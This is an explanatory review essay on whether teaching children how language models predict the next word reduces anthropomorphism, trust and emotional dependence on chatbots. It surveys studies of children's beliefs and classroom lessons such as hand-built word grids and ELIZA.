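# Does teaching children how language models work reduce anthropomorphism and unhealthy attachment?

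## The claim, and what it means by anthropomorphism, trust and attachment

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next. Children use them for information and learning and, according to UNICEF's *When AI becomes a friend* (2026), also for advice, support and sometimes relationships. In the last few years, schools, charities and companies have begun to teach children how these programs work. This teaching is usually called AI literacy, though the term has no single definition, as Gecker and Bynum reported in *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (2026). Much of it, such as the scripted lessons Google offers teachers, covers errors, bias and safe use. Some of it is taught in the hope that a child who knows a chatbot only predicts words will stop treating it as a person, and will then be less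 likely to become attached to it or depend on it.

Penn State's *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You* (2026) states that hope nearly in full. It advises parents to explain that chatbots produce responses from collected data and language patterns, without real thoughts or emotions, and that they cannot replace friends or family. It says that hearing this "may reduce confusion" and may lead children to turn to other people when they want company or are in trouble. Penn State supports this claim with an article on the ethics of companion apps, rather than a trial comparing children who heard the explanation with children who did not.

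Other organisations make weaker claims. Parent Zone's *Helping your child understand AI chatbots*, written for British families, lists "emotional or dependent attachments" among the harms and suggests that media literacy, including a general grasp of how chatbots work, can help against them. Common Sense Education suggests teaching two lessons on how AI works before *AI Chatbots & Friendship*, its 15-minute lesson for American pupils aged about 11 to 18. The Canadian organisation MediaSmarts has a single lesson that covers both how language models work and whether a chatbot can be a true friend. *How anthropomorphism hinders AI education*, from the British charity the Raspberry Pi Foundation, makes a claim about pupils' beliefs but not their attachment. It says that if the foundation's approach is right, pupils will be more likely to see AI products as "data-driven applications and not sentient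 machines".

Some people inside the field also have doubts. Tench (2026) argues in *Agency-Centered Framework for AI Literacy* that knowing how the technology works is crucial but "not enough", and that people also need to understand their own values and goals and the business models behind the tools.

### Five links

The hope is that a lesson will change what a child understands, which will change what she believes about the machine's mind, then how far she trusts it, then how close she feels to it, and finally whether she depends on it. Each step requires something different to be true.

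1. *Understanding.* She can explain in her own words where a chatbot's sentences come from, and can still do it at home a month later, with the chatbot in front of her.
2. *Mind attribution*, meaning what a person says the machine can think, want or feel. She concludes from the mechanism that the chatbot has no feelings and does not care about her.
3. *Trust.* Having concluded this, she checks its answers more, or confides in it less.
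4. *Closeness.* Her fondness for it rested on the belief or the trust, and so fades with them.
5. *Emotional dependence.* Fondness was what kept her coming back for comfort, and not loneliness, say, or the fact that the chatbot is awake at two in the morning.

The second link does not follow automatically from the first. A child who learns that her mother's speech comes from cells passing signals does not conclude that her mother feels nothing. To conclude from "it predicts words" that "it has no feelings", she needs a further premise, that things which work this way do not feel, and adults usually supply it. Children's Mercy (2026), an American children's hospital, suggests that parents tell older children that AI "predicts what comes next", and then that it "does not actually think or feel". The first statement is a mechanism explanation, which describes how the machine produces its behaviour.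 The second is a capacity explanation, which describes what it lacks, and a child can take in either explanation without the other.

In a discussion under the Raspberry Pi Foundation's article, Jan Ander made a related point. The people who founded AI research knew their mathematics very well, and they still gave the field a name with "intelligence" in it and asked whether machines can think. Understanding the statistics clearly did not stop them from using human terms. (As evidence this is slight, since a person can call a program intelligent without supposing that it has feelings.)

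There are also reasons to doubt the later links. AACAP's *AI Chatbots*, advice from American child psychiatrists, says AI companions appeal to the young because they are always available, expect nothing in return, agree with users, give compliments and are predictable. None of these requires the user to believe that the companion is a person. The same advice warns that some young users may form strong emotional connections to companions "and begin to think of them as real people", which puts the attachment before the belief. If that is the usual order, a lesson that targets the belief addresses a result of the attachment, not its cause.

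A lesson could greatly improve children's scores on a quiz about language models and have almost no effect on dependence, even if every link holds, because the effect can shrink at each link. Researchers often express an effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores. They usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. Suppose a lesson improves understanding by a *d* of 0.8, and each link passes on half the effect. Mind attribution then shifts by 0.4, trust by 0.2, closeness by 0.1 and dependence by 0.05. A trial would need more than 6,000 children in each group to have a good chance of detecting the effect on dependence. The halving is invented for illustration, and the real links may be stronger or may not exist.

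A lesson can also affect trust directly, without teaching children how the tool works or whether it has a mind. Gecker and Bynum watched a trainer in Charleston, South Carolina, ask an AI tool for a map of the world in front of an audience of teachers. The map labelled Egypt "Sopth" and Mali "Mail". The trainer recommended the demonstration to anyone who wants children not to "over trust these tools", and it may well work for that purpose.

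### What next-word prediction is

Developers train a language model on huge quantities of text from books and the internet. The training adjusts the model until it is good at estimating how likely each possible continuation of a given text is. The Raspberry Pi Foundation compares this to the autocomplete function on a phone. The model works in tokens, small units of text that are often whole words or pieces of words, but an example can use whole words.

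Suppose a child has typed that a friend was mean to her at school, and the chatbot's reply so far reads "I'm sorry you had such a". The model computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The four likeliest might look like this (the numbers are made up):

| Candidate | Probability |
|---|---|
| bad | 0.45 |
| hard | 0.25 |
| rough | 0.15 |
| horrible | 0.05 |

All other words share the remaining 0.10. The program then draws one word at random, as if from a bag of a hundred slips with 45 marked "bad", 25 marked "hard" and so on. If it draws "rough", as it will about 15 times in a hundred, it adds the word to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for what follows "I'm sorry you had such a rough". This time "day" might get 0.80 and "time" 0.10. The process repeats until the program draws a special marker for the end of the reply.

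Teachers hope a child will notice that the explanation of how a language model produces a sympathetic sentence involves only text and probabilities. That explanation doesn't cover how the model calculates the probabilities, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic that researchers only partly understand. "It only predicts the next word" correctly describes how the text is produced, but it is a poor guide to how good the text can be.

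It also doesn't fully explain why a chatbot seems nice. After only its first training, a model might continue the child's message with a second complaint or an advertisement, because text on the internet often continues that way. Companies therefore train it further, on sample conversations and on ratings of its replies, to make helpful and friendly continuations more likely. The AILit Framework, a set of teaching goals from the OECD and the European Commission, covers this kind of training in a line about systems that improve by trial and error, "guided by feedback and rewards".

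A lesson that covers only next-word prediction leaves out the features most likely to make a child feel known, which come from memory and product design. Many chatbots store notes from earlier conversations and add them to the text the model predicts from, so a chatbot can ask about a dog that a child mentioned last week. Common Sense Education's *Designed to Feel Human* teaches pupils to notice when a chatbot agrees with them, asks how they are doing or sounds sure of itself. Companion chatbots, those designed or used mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support, also take on personality traits, as Scholastic's *Is This REALLY Your Friend?* explains to pupils. In UNICEF's *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots*, the researcher Samia Firmino describes apps that advertise companions "with a soul".

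### Belief and behaviour

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits such as feelings, intentions or thoughts to something that is not human. Researchers use the term broadly. In *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, Festerling and Siraj (2021) reviewed the research with a focus on children and voice assistants such as Alexa. They apply the term to behaviours, feelings and perceptions, and they find little agreement on its limits.

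The important distinction for judging a lesson is between mind attribution, which is a belief, and social treatment, which is behaviour such as thanking a machine, confiding in it or comforting it, whatever one believes about it. A boy who says goodnight to the smart speaker every evening, but tells his father it wouldn't be sad if he forgot because it's a speaker, scores high on social treatment and low on mind attribution. His sister may believe that the speaker gets tired and still shout at it.

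Festerling and Siraj warn against reading the boy's goodnight as a mistake. Young children often treat toys as people, but they firmly grasp the difference between imagination and reality, so their anthropomorphism is not just naive confusion. This is a problem for Penn State's version of the claim, which is about reducing confusion, because an explanation has nothing to correct if a child is not confused. Festerling and Siraj also point out that children rarely see adults talking seriously to toys but may often see them talking to voice assistants, and may conclude that the assistant is a serious conversation partner. Some children could therefore treat assistants socially simply because they are imitating their parents, and a lesson on probabilities would not change that.

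Teaching materials mostly try to change the belief by changing the vocabulary. The Raspberry Pi Foundation prefers teachers to say that a smart speaker "receives input" rather than "listens". Under the AILit Framework, pupils identify misleading phrases such as "AI thinks" and find better ones. A pupil may learn to speak this way and still say please to the speaker. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the teacher was worried about the belief or the behaviour.

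### Two kinds of trust

Trust in answers is willingness to accept what the machine says as correct. The map demonstration in Charleston concerns this kind of trust, as does the part of the AILit Framework in which pupils decide whether to accept, revise or reject an AI system's output. Personal trust is the belief that the machine is honest, means well and can be confided in. *Closeness, trust, and perceived social support in child-robot relationship formation* (van Straten, Kühne and colleagues, 2020) uses this second sense. It defines trust as a belief that the other is benevolent and honest, as psychologists had defined trust between people.

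A child can trust a chatbot's answers without trusting it with secrets, and the reverse is also possible. One twelve-year-old might copy its answers to every fraction problem but never confide in it, while another tells it about his parents' divorce but double-checks what it says about history. The two kinds of trust also relate differently to the belief that a chatbot has a mind. People trust a calculator's answers without thinking it has a mind, so a child who stops believing that a chatbot has feelings has no particular reason to doubt its arithmetic, though she does have a reason to stop thinking that it means well.

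Lower trust in answers isn't always an improvement, either. Chatbots are often right, and a child who rejects correct answers along with wrong ones is warier but no better at judging them. With personal trust, the worry is mainly about too much of it. Gallagher (2025), in *How AI Can Impact Adolescent Well-Being*, quotes a health advisory in which the American Psychological Association reasons from the second link to the third. It says adolescents may struggle to tell simulated empathy from human understanding, and so are likely to have "heightened trust in" AI characters, especially those that pose as friends or mentors. This expert inference about teenagers gives a reason to hope the lessons would help, but it doesn't establish that teaching the difference would lower the trust.

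### Closeness, attachment and dependence

People use "attachment" for almost any fondness, so the word covers three different things. Closeness is a feeling of connection that could grow into friendship. Attachment, in the narrower sense psychologists have used since John Bowlby's work, means that a child seeks comfort from one particular figure when frightened or upset, and protests when separated from it. Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot for comfort or company that causes distress when the chatbot is absent or that displaces other relationships.

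A nine-year-old girl might call a chatbot her friend, laugh at its jokes and tell her class about it. When the tablet breaks, she shrugs and goes out on her bicycle, and when she falls off, she runs to her father. She feels close to the chatbot but shows neither attachment nor dependence. An adult who heard only the word "friend" might worry, but a lesson that persuaded her to stop using the word would prevent no harm.

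Children need attachments to their parents, so attachment is not harmful in itself. The people who write the warnings worry most about dependence, which is hard to recognise from outside. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *AI Companions* lists five signs: a child pulls away from family and friends, drops hobbies, has changes of mood, gets worse marks at school, and would rather deal with AI than with people. Only the last sign mentions AI. The other four would also fit a depressed or bullied child who had never used a chatbot, or who had started using one because of the depression or bullying.

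### How researchers measure these things in children

Rating scales are the most common tool for measuring closeness and personal trust. Van Straten and colleagues developed three short ones and validated them with 87 Dutch children aged 7 to 11, who rated a small humanoid robot named Nao. To measure closeness, the children rated statements such as "Nao is a friend" and "I feel comfortable around Nao" on a five-point scale from "does not apply at all" to "applies completely". The trust statements all began with "I feel that" to make clear that they were about the child's own experience. The third scale measured perceived social support, with items such as "If I were in trouble, I could count on Nao". None of the scales measures distress at separation or whether the robot crowds out friends, so a high score does not show attachment or dependence.

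Interviews suit mind attribution better, because an interviewer can ask why. A form would record both "no, because it's not alive" and "no, because my teacher said so" as "no". Observation suits social treatment and trust in answers. *Do You Trust It... or Check It?*, a 2026 study, looks at whether children check an AI's contributions during a game. Observed behaviour is a weaker guide to feelings because, as van Straten and colleagues point out, one behaviour can go with several states of mind. A child who stares at a robot may be fond of it or may expect it to break. They add that questionnaires and observation frequently give inconsistent results when a study uses both.

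Children also tend to give the answer they think an adult would like. Van Straten and colleagues suspect that this tendency causes the ceiling effects common in robot studies, where so many children choose the top of the scale that differences between groups can't be detected. To discourage such answers, they marked the five points on their scale with bars of rising height instead of smiling and frowning faces.

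Lessons make it harder to tell from children's answers what they believe. Suppose a teacher tells a class on Monday that a chatbot has no feelings, and on Tuesday a researcher asks the children whether it does. If most say no, they may have changed their minds, or they may be repeating a sentence they remember or one they know adults want to hear. Their answers would be the same in each case. Children who repeat what they were taught may also believe it, as they do when they are told that the Earth is round.

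Some study designs make it easier to tell whether children have changed their beliefs or are repeating the lesson. If the lesson explained only the mechanism and never mentioned feelings, a change in what children say about feelings is harder to explain as memory. Researchers can also wait a few weeks before asking, have someone the class doesn't associate with the lesson ask the questions, or ask about a machine the lesson didn't cover. The best option is to watch how a child uses a chatbot when no one is asking questions, because repeating a sentence about feelings is much easier than changing whom she goes to when she is upset.

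## What children believe about chatbots before any lesson

A lesson can only reduce a belief that children already hold. If most ten-year-olds think chatbots have no feelings, even a good lesson saying so will barely change the average. So it matters what children of different ages believe before the lesson, and where those beliefs come from.

### Why people see minds in machines

The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a widely cited three-factor theory of anthropomorphism in 2007. As Festerling and Siraj describe it, people can't see inside another being, so they guess what is there from what they know best, which is themselves and other humans. This ready knowledge is the first factor. The second, "effectance motivation", is the wish to understand, predict and control the things around us. The third, "sociality motivation", is the wish for company and approval.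 Both wishes affect how readily people rely on their knowledge of humans.

Suppose a companion chatbot greets a ten-year-old girl with "I missed you". She knows people who say this usually mean it. If she assumes the chatbot means it too, she can predict it will want to hear about her day. If she has had a lonely week, she would also like it to be true.

Learning how a chatbot works gives a child another explanation for its friendly greeting, which is that the program produced those words because people often write them in greetings. This may also satisfy some of the child's wish to understand. It helps much less with prediction. Knowing that a chatbot draws words according to their probabilities doesn't let anyone work out its next reply, while a child who treats it as a friendly person will guess roughly right most of the time. The explanation also does nothing to relieve loneliness. If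 children see chatbots as people partly out of curiosity and partly out of loneliness, lessons should change the beliefs of curious children more than those of lonely ones, who are the children adults worry about most.

### How children think AI works

Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), in *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning*, questioned 106 children in grades 3 to 8 (roughly 8 to 14 years old) at a science outreach day at an American university. The children first solved puzzles by spotting the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Researchers also use this kind of puzzle to test AI. The children then wrote down whether they thought AI could solve the puzzles and, if so, how.

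The answers split almost evenly among what the researchers call the inherent, deductive and inductive models. Thirty-four children treated reasoning as something AI simply has (inherent). One fifth-grader wrote that AI could solve the puzzles "because they are really smart". Another 34 thought AI applies rules or knowledge that people have given it (deductive). The other 38 thought it finds patterns in data (inductive), which is the closest of the three to how a language model is made.

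Older children gave better answers. The inherent model became rarer with each grade and disappeared after grade 6, and by grade 7 the inductive model was the most common. The association between grade and model was moderate (Cramér's V was 0.39, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one). The results for the youngest and oldest children are uncertain, because only two were in grade 3 and only 21 were in grades 7 and 8.

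Experience with AI seemed to matter less than age, since children who had used chatbots did not differ significantly from those who hadn't. *Do Children Really Understand That AI Cannot Feel?* (Children of the Digital Age, 2026) reports that Antonia Rosada and Nicole Krämer found something similar among German primary school pupils, who could operate a chatbot but had large gaps in their explanations of what AI is. Most children under about twelve, including those who think programmers wrote a chatbot's rules, could therefore learn something from a lesson on how language models learn from text.

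It is less clear that such a lesson would change what children think about AI and feelings. Before the main study, Dangol and colleagues asked eight children to invent puzzles that would be easy for a person and hard for AI. One nine-year-old girl, who had no idea how AI works, said it could solve the grid puzzles because "it knows everything". But she expected it to fail a puzzle she drew about how to start a relationship, because "AI doesn't know about relationships". Children in the larger group also described AI as limited by its inability to engage with emotions or human experience, whichever of the three models they held.

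The researchers had expected more anthropomorphism. They suspect the abstract puzzles may have put the children in an abstract frame of mind, and children at a science event probably know more about computers than most. Even so, some children seem to reach the capacity explanation without the mechanism explanation, so teaching them the mechanism may do little to change their beliefs about whether chatbots have feelings.

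Some of the children also made the opposite mistake of underestimating AI. They expected it to miss a joke about baseball, or to fail to pick the odd one out from a zombie, a witch, a unicorn and a ghost. Chatbots can now do this sort of thing. A lesson that stresses that a chatbot "only" predicts the next word would not correct this mistake and might make it worse.

### What they think it can feel

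Younger children are much more generous. Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, had 23 American children aged 5 and 6 make up stories with a chatbot, with a parent, and then with both together. The chatbot was a version of ChatGPT that spoke through an animated red panda called Fluffo. Afterwards a researcher asked the children yes-or-no questions about what Fluffo and their parent could do, with five questions for each kind of ability. The average numbers of "yes" answers were:

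| Ability | Chatbot | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving (such as seeing, hearing) | 4.00 | 4.95 |
| Feeling (such as happiness, sadness) | 3.57 | 4.86 |
| Imagining (such as pretending, joking) | 3.71 | 4.57 |
| Knowing (such as understanding, learning) | 4.44 | 4.85 |

The children knew that Fluffo was not the same as Mum or Dad, but on average they still said it had most of the feelings on the list. Individual children said yes to anywhere from none to all five of the questions about feelings.

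The scores probably overstate what the children believed about the machine. The researchers introduced Fluffo as a character who lived in the nearby mountains, and invited the children to ask it questions, such as what its favourite food was. A child who says that Fluffo can be sad may be talking about the character, as she would about a bear in a picture book. The researchers also didn't ask about a toy or a simpler machine, so it's unclear how many children would have said yes whatever they were asked about. Only two of the 23 children had used an AI chatbot before, and all 23 came from white, mostly well-educated families.

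During the stories, the children wore caps that used near-infrared light to track blood oxygen at the front of the brain. Eighteen children gave usable recordings. When alone with the chatbot, those who credited it with more perception had more activity in the right dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in working out what others are thinking (a correlation of 0.68). When a parent joined in, the correlation was negative (−0.66). Kim and colleagues suggest that the parent was helping the child make sense of the chatbot. But the session with both the parent and the chatbot always came last, so the children may have got used to the chatbot by then. Researchers also can't tell from activity in this region what a child concluded about the chatbot's mind.

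The study's behavioural results are more relevant to whether lessons could reduce dependence. Children who attributed more of a mind to the chatbot did not take more turns talking to it, and were no more likely to choose it as their favourite partner. With so few children, the researchers could easily have missed a modest link, but this is an early sign that how much of a mind children attribute to a chatbot can vary separately from how socially they treat it.

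Research on home voice assistants covers more ages. In their summary of it, Dangol and colleagues report that children of 3 and 4 are more likely to attribute emotions or intentions to systems that respond to them. Children of 6 to 10 better understand what the systems do, but often judge a system's intelligence by its speed or how well it interacts. Teresa Flanagan and colleagues surveyed children aged 4 to 11, who attributed more humanlike thoughts and emotions to Alexa than to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Kim and colleagues cite another study, in which children of 5 to 7 attributed thoughts and feelings to smart speakers and counted them as part of the family.

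Older children can draw fairly fine distinctions between voice assistants and people. In their earlier research with primary school children, Festerling and Siraj found that the children rated voice assistants as faster and more accurate than people on facts, and people as better at conversation, common sense and creativity. Another group of researchers found that children were happy for an assistant to make them laugh, for instance with farting noises, but found the idea of the assistant itself laughing very disturbing.

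Children may see chatbots as less able to feel than people partly because they can see a person's body. Ying Xu and colleagues tested this in *What makes children perceive or not perceive minds in generative AI?* (2025), with 119 children aged 4 to 8. Each child took part in a storytelling activity with a chatbot, with an adult in the room, or with an adult whose voice came through a speaker. According to Children of the Digital Age, the children generally thought the chatbot had some ability to think and act, but less capacity for experience than the adult they could see. The difference was less clear when they could only hear the adult.

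Rosada and Krämer describe their German pupils' beliefs as selective anthropomorphism, meaning that the children attributed some human qualities to a chatbot but not others. For example, a child might say that it thinks but can't feel pain. Most of the pupils believed that the chatbot genuinely wanted to help them, but they were less confident that it could keep a secret. Both beliefs are parts of personal trust, and a lesson meant to lower that trust would have much more room to change the first.

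McStay and Bakir (2026), in *Do AI Companions Understand?*, surveyed 1,009 British users of companion chatbots aged 13 to 18 and found that even at this age, most believed these systems can think or understand. Teenagers who believe this may be more likely to start using a companion chatbot, so the result can't be assumed to hold for teenagers in general.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has surveyed a wider group. Its *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), published in November, gathers its research on AI companions. According to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*, Ofcom found that 81% of people aged 11 to 17 had used a chatbot in the previous six months, compared with 64% of adults. About 9% of users aged 8 to 17 had used one for company or as someone to talk to. Children of the Digital Age adds that 69% of users in that age range felt supported by the chatbot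 they used.

None of these figures measures how many children think a chatbot can feel. A boy can feel supported by a chatbot that explains fractions, as he can by a textbook, without thinking that it cares about him. Far more children feel supported by chatbots (69%) than go to them for company (9%), so a lesson that treated every feeling of support as a warning sign would be aimed mostly at children who are getting help with something else.

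### Whom they would rather ask

In an experiment at Uppsala University in Sweden, published in September 2026, Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and two other researchers compared children's trust in a chatbot with their trust in a parent. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes the experiment in detail. Seventy children took part, half aged six and half aged eight. Each had a phone connected to a parent in a nearby room and a tablet running ChatGPT's voice mode, and had to choose whether the parent or ChatGPT would answer each of 21 questions. Seven questions were about facts, such as the distance to the moon, seven were about the child's own life, such as their first word, and seven were about other people, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot but says nothing.

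The researchers scored each set of questions from −7 (always the parent) to +7 (always ChatGPT). For facts, the six-year-olds averaged 2.23 and the eight-year-olds 2.09, which means they chose ChatGPT for four or five questions out of seven. For questions about their own lives, both groups preferred the parent, with averages of −2.60 and −4.26. The researchers had predicted both results but had made no prediction about questions on other people. For those, both groups again preferred ChatGPT, with averages of 2.74 and 2.83. These were slightly higher than the averages for facts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

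Still, 82% of the children said that ChatGPT could make mistakes, as did 94% of the eight-year-olds. The older children were more aware of this, yet only one of the 35 eight-year-olds said that a parent knew more than the AI, while the six-year-olds were evenly split. It is reasonable to hold both views, since parents make mistakes too. A lesson that tells eight-year-olds that chatbots can be wrong would tell nearly all of them something they already know, but they may not act on it. Ofcom's earlier research, as Digit.fyi reported, found that few British children questioned the accuracy of what AI produced.

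The experiment measured trust in answers, and even that result needs caution. The children had about five minutes to chat with ChatGPT beforehand but no equivalent warm-up with the parent, and talking to ChatGPT may have been a novelty. They all came from one Swedish university city. The researchers didn't ask why the children chose as they did, so nobody knows whether they thought ChatGPT understood people, thought it had read a lot about people, or simply found it more fun to ask. Other work supports the basic finding about facts. In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026), Lauren Girouard and Susan Gelman write that by age 7 children say they prefer a smart device to parents, teachers and friends as a source of facts.

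Explaining how a chatbot works might even increase this kind of trust. Festerling and Siraj found that children said voice assistants are accurate because they are programmed and connected to the internet. They also cite fieldwork by the sociologist Sherry Turkle, in which some children argued that machines are more reliable and trustworthy than people because they can be programmed. A child who reasons this way may well trust a chatbot more after learning that it was trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

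### A mistake or a new category?

Festerling and Siraj question whether beliefs like these should be called mistakes. They take up a hypothesis from Peter Kahn and colleagues that people may be coming to see intelligent machines as a new category, which doesn't fit the old divisions between living and non-living or human and non-human. Adults grew up when only people talked, but children who have heard machines talk since birth may not see speech as a sign of being human. An adult who divides everything into living and non-living would think a child was confused for calling a smart speaker "sort of alive", but the child may be describing a third category.

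In support, Festerling and Siraj cite an experiment with 240 people aged 3 to 18, in which discomfort at very humanlike machines appeared only at about age 9 to 11. This suggests that children learn from experience what a machine should be like, so children with different experience could learn something different. The experiment doesn't show that they form a new category. More direct evidence comes from an older study in which children with a lot of exposure to robots thought differently about intelligence and aliveness, but Festerling and Siraj noted in 2021 that nobody had replicated it.

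If these beliefs are mistakes, children should grow out of them as they learn more, but if they reflect a new category, they should last. So far, the belief that machines feel looks more like a mistake, since it is most common in the youngest children and weaker in older ones. Most of the teenagers in McStay and Bakir's survey still believed that machines think, which makes that belief look more like a category. These conclusions are tentative because the studies used different machines and different groups of children, and nobody followed the same children as they grew up.

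Even if the new-category argument is right, some beliefs about chatbots are better than others. Festerling and Siraj base their case on the philosopher William James's pragmatism, which holds that ideas are true so far as they work in dealing with the world. By that standard, a belief is wrong if it leads a child to expect something that won't happen, however she categorizes the chatbot. "It knows everything" is wrong because she will eventually rely on a wrong answer. "It won't tell anyone" is also wrong if the company stores her conversations and its staff can read them.

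A child who believes a chatbot gets lonely when she is away is also mistaken, and she may stay up late to keep it company. Explaining how chatbots work could help directly here, because an ordinary chatbot computes its reply when a message arrives and isn't waiting for her while she sleeps. A teacher can explain this without settling whether a machine could ever feel anything.

A pupil who says a chatbot "thinks" is harder to call wrong. Pupils who expect a chatbot to work through a maths problem will usually be right, and adults who know the technology well disagree about whether to call that thinking. Teaching pupils to avoid the phrase "it thinks", as the AILit Framework does, may not correct any mistaken expectation.

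A girl who calls a chatbot "my friend" may be right or wrong, depending on what she means. It will answer her kindly at two in the morning, but it won't come to find her if she stops talking to it. If she believes it would, she may not discover her mistake until she needs someone to come.

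## How lessons explain language models to children

Most children already have some idea of how a chatbot produces its answers, and a lesson on next-word prediction has to replace it. In *Testing, Socializing, Exploring*, Belghith, Mahdavi Goloujeh and colleagues (2024) let 24 American children aged 10 to 14 try ChatGPT in small groups at a science museum, without teaching them anything first. The children made eight remarks about how it worked, and the researchers judged all eight to be mistaken. An 11-year-old remarked that "it types so fast", a 13-year-old boy assumed it had to search the web, and a 14-year-old girl assumed it was connected to Google.

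Adults understand chatbots little better than children do. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reports that 28% of surveyed American adults knew that a chatbot guesses which words should come next. Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each answer.

Correcting a child who thinks a person is typing the replies should change what she believes about the chatbot's mind, because she had good reason to believe that whoever was answering her had feelings. A child who thinks the chatbot looks up its answers in a database may trust them too much, but she has no particular reason to think a database is fond of her. Learning that the chatbot composes new sentences may even make it seem more like a person to her.

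### Guessing the next word by hand

The cheapest lessons need no computer. Swift (2026), in *LLMs Unplugged*, describes a 90-minute session in which learners build a tiny language model from a page of a children's book. They draw a grid with a row and a column for each word, and whenever one word follows another they put a tally mark in the matching square. Suppose the page reads: "See the dog run. See the cat. The dog can see the cat. The dog can run." The finished grid holds these counts:

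| Word | What comes next |
|---|---|
| the | dog 3, cat 2 |
| dog | can 2, run 1 |
| can | see 1, run 1 |
| see | the 3 |
| cat | full stop 2 |
| run | full stop 2 |
| full stop | the 2, see 1 |

To write a new sentence, the learners start with "the" and look at its row, which has five marks. They roll a die and take "dog" on 1 to 3 and "cat" on 4 or 5, rolling again on a 6. They then go to the row for that word and repeat the process until they reach a full stop. One possible result is "The dog can see the dog run", which appears nowhere on the page.

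This exercise is a good answer to the idea that a language model is a database, because learners have seen a new sentence come from a grid that contains no sentences. Nobody needed to know what a dog is to produce it. Younger pupils can do the same exercise by cutting up the text and sorting the words into buckets. The lesson plan *language models* uses *Green Eggs and Ham* for this because so many of the book's sentences start with "I".

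Swift also offers optional extensions that make the exercise more like a commercial chatbot. In one, learners generate several outputs and vote on them, then add 1 to the counts that produced the outputs they liked and subtract 1 from the counts that produced those they rejected. This is a paper version of the training on people's ratings that makes chatbots friendly. It may be the most useful part for a child who wonders why a chatbot is so nice to her, but it isn't included in the standard session.

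Some lessons have pupils choose the words themselves. *Act Out An LLM*, from Model AI Assignments, is a 15-minute activity for American pupils from about age 10 that needs no mathematics. The class gets the prompt "Tell me a fun fact about potatoes" and the first word of the reply, "Potato", then votes on each following word from a small bank. Pupils vote for sensible words because they know what potatoes are, so they could easily conclude that a language model chooses words for the same reason. The activity's notes warn that pupils may anthropomorphize language models by overextending their experience.

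Using dice avoids this problem. In Fasiang and Long's *Large Language MadLibs*, pupils aged about 12 to 18 first fill the blanks in a story by rolling dice to pick words from the same list each time, whatever the surrounding sentence. In a second lesson, the list depends on the word they have just rolled. The sentences improve, and pupils discuss how gender bias has got into the probabilities. But pupils are given those probabilities, so they don't learn where a real model gets them, which the tally marks do show.

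There is little evidence of what children learn from these lessons. Swift has run the activities with about 400 people, most of them senior Australian public servants, but has not tested their understanding before and after. Participants most often said that language models are "just" doing probability at scale, without reasoning or understanding. A ten-year-old may not draw the same conclusion from learning how the models work. Swift accepts that the materials will not, on their own, stop people from falling in love with chatbots.

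### Training a small model

Older pupils can help train a real, though very small, language model. For *Building babyGPTs*, Morales-Navarro, Noh and Kafai (2025) ran a five-day workshop for 35 American pupils aged 14 and 15, all of whom had studied programming. One team of three wanted to generate Marvel screenplays. They argued about which films to include, pasted scripts into a file and ran a program that split the text into tokens, until they had about 80,000 tokens. A researcher then trained one version of the model for five minutes and another for an hour.

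The next day the team gave the one-hour model prompts such as "Make Captain America evil". They read the results aloud in serious voices and laughed. One pupil complained that nobody could tell who was speaking, and said the text sounded like "someone drunk trying to write this". The exercise is meant to show that people choose a model's training data, and that its output depends on that data and on how long they train it.

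Morales-Navarro, Noh and colleagues (2026) went further in *Building to Understand*, working with 16 teenagers of the same age at an American science centre. The teenagers acted out the parts of an artificial neuron, the small unit of arithmetic from which language models are built. They adjusted how random the output was and cleaned up their texts so that the researchers could retrain the models. The seven projects included a generator of recipes from children's television and one that combined the cartoon *Bluey* with horror films.

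Several of the teenagers picked up good explanations. One said the output depended on "some probability of word tokens". Another said that after the neuron exercise he saw "a lot more calculation" in a language model than shuffling things together. But teenagers also said that a model gives the average or most common answer, or that it searches the texts it was trained on. Some held several of these ideas at once. During a week of building language models, which followed four workshops in the spring, one explained that the AI "starts with searching, then it thinks of it". The researchers did not count how many teenagers held each idea, so the study shows only that these misunderstandings can persist through a long and careful lesson.

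His use of "thinks" may not mean much. Morales-Navarro and colleagues cite the learning researcher Roy Pea, who argued in 1986 that students who talk like this do not literally believe the computer has a mind, and that they use the comparison because they don't yet have the technical words.

The clearest measured gain in understanding comes from a study of adults. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, Pope and Tedre (2026) had 162 first-year students at a Finnish university train a small model in a web browser as homework and watch its output change from random characters to readable text. Before and after the task, the students explained why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange text. Mentions of failed web searches or bad translation from English fell from 37 to 10, and the share of students who blamed the training data rose from 13% to 38%.

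This is a real improvement for one homework assignment, but the study had no comparison group. The assignment had also just told students to try different training texts, which probably prompted some of the new answers. The study measured only the students' understanding, not their beliefs about the model's mind.

### Talking to ELIZA

*What Students Learned After Chatting With A 1960s Therapist-Bot* (Aniefuna, 2026) describes how a teacher at an independent school in New York City began a lesson by having her middle-school pupils talk to ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a therapist. ELIZA turns what people type into questions. For instance, a rule might turn "I am X" into "How long have you been X?" and change "my" to "your", so that "I am angry with my sister" becomes "How long have you been angry with your sister?" When no useful rule matches, ELIZA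 replies with a stock phrase such as "tell me more".

The pupils were soon frustrated. One accused ELIZA of "gaslighting", and when pupils insulted it, it replied, "We were discussing you, not me." They then built similar bots in MIT App Inventor, a tool for making apps from blocks of code, and explained what each block did. They worked out that the bot was swapping words and rearranging sentences, not thinking.

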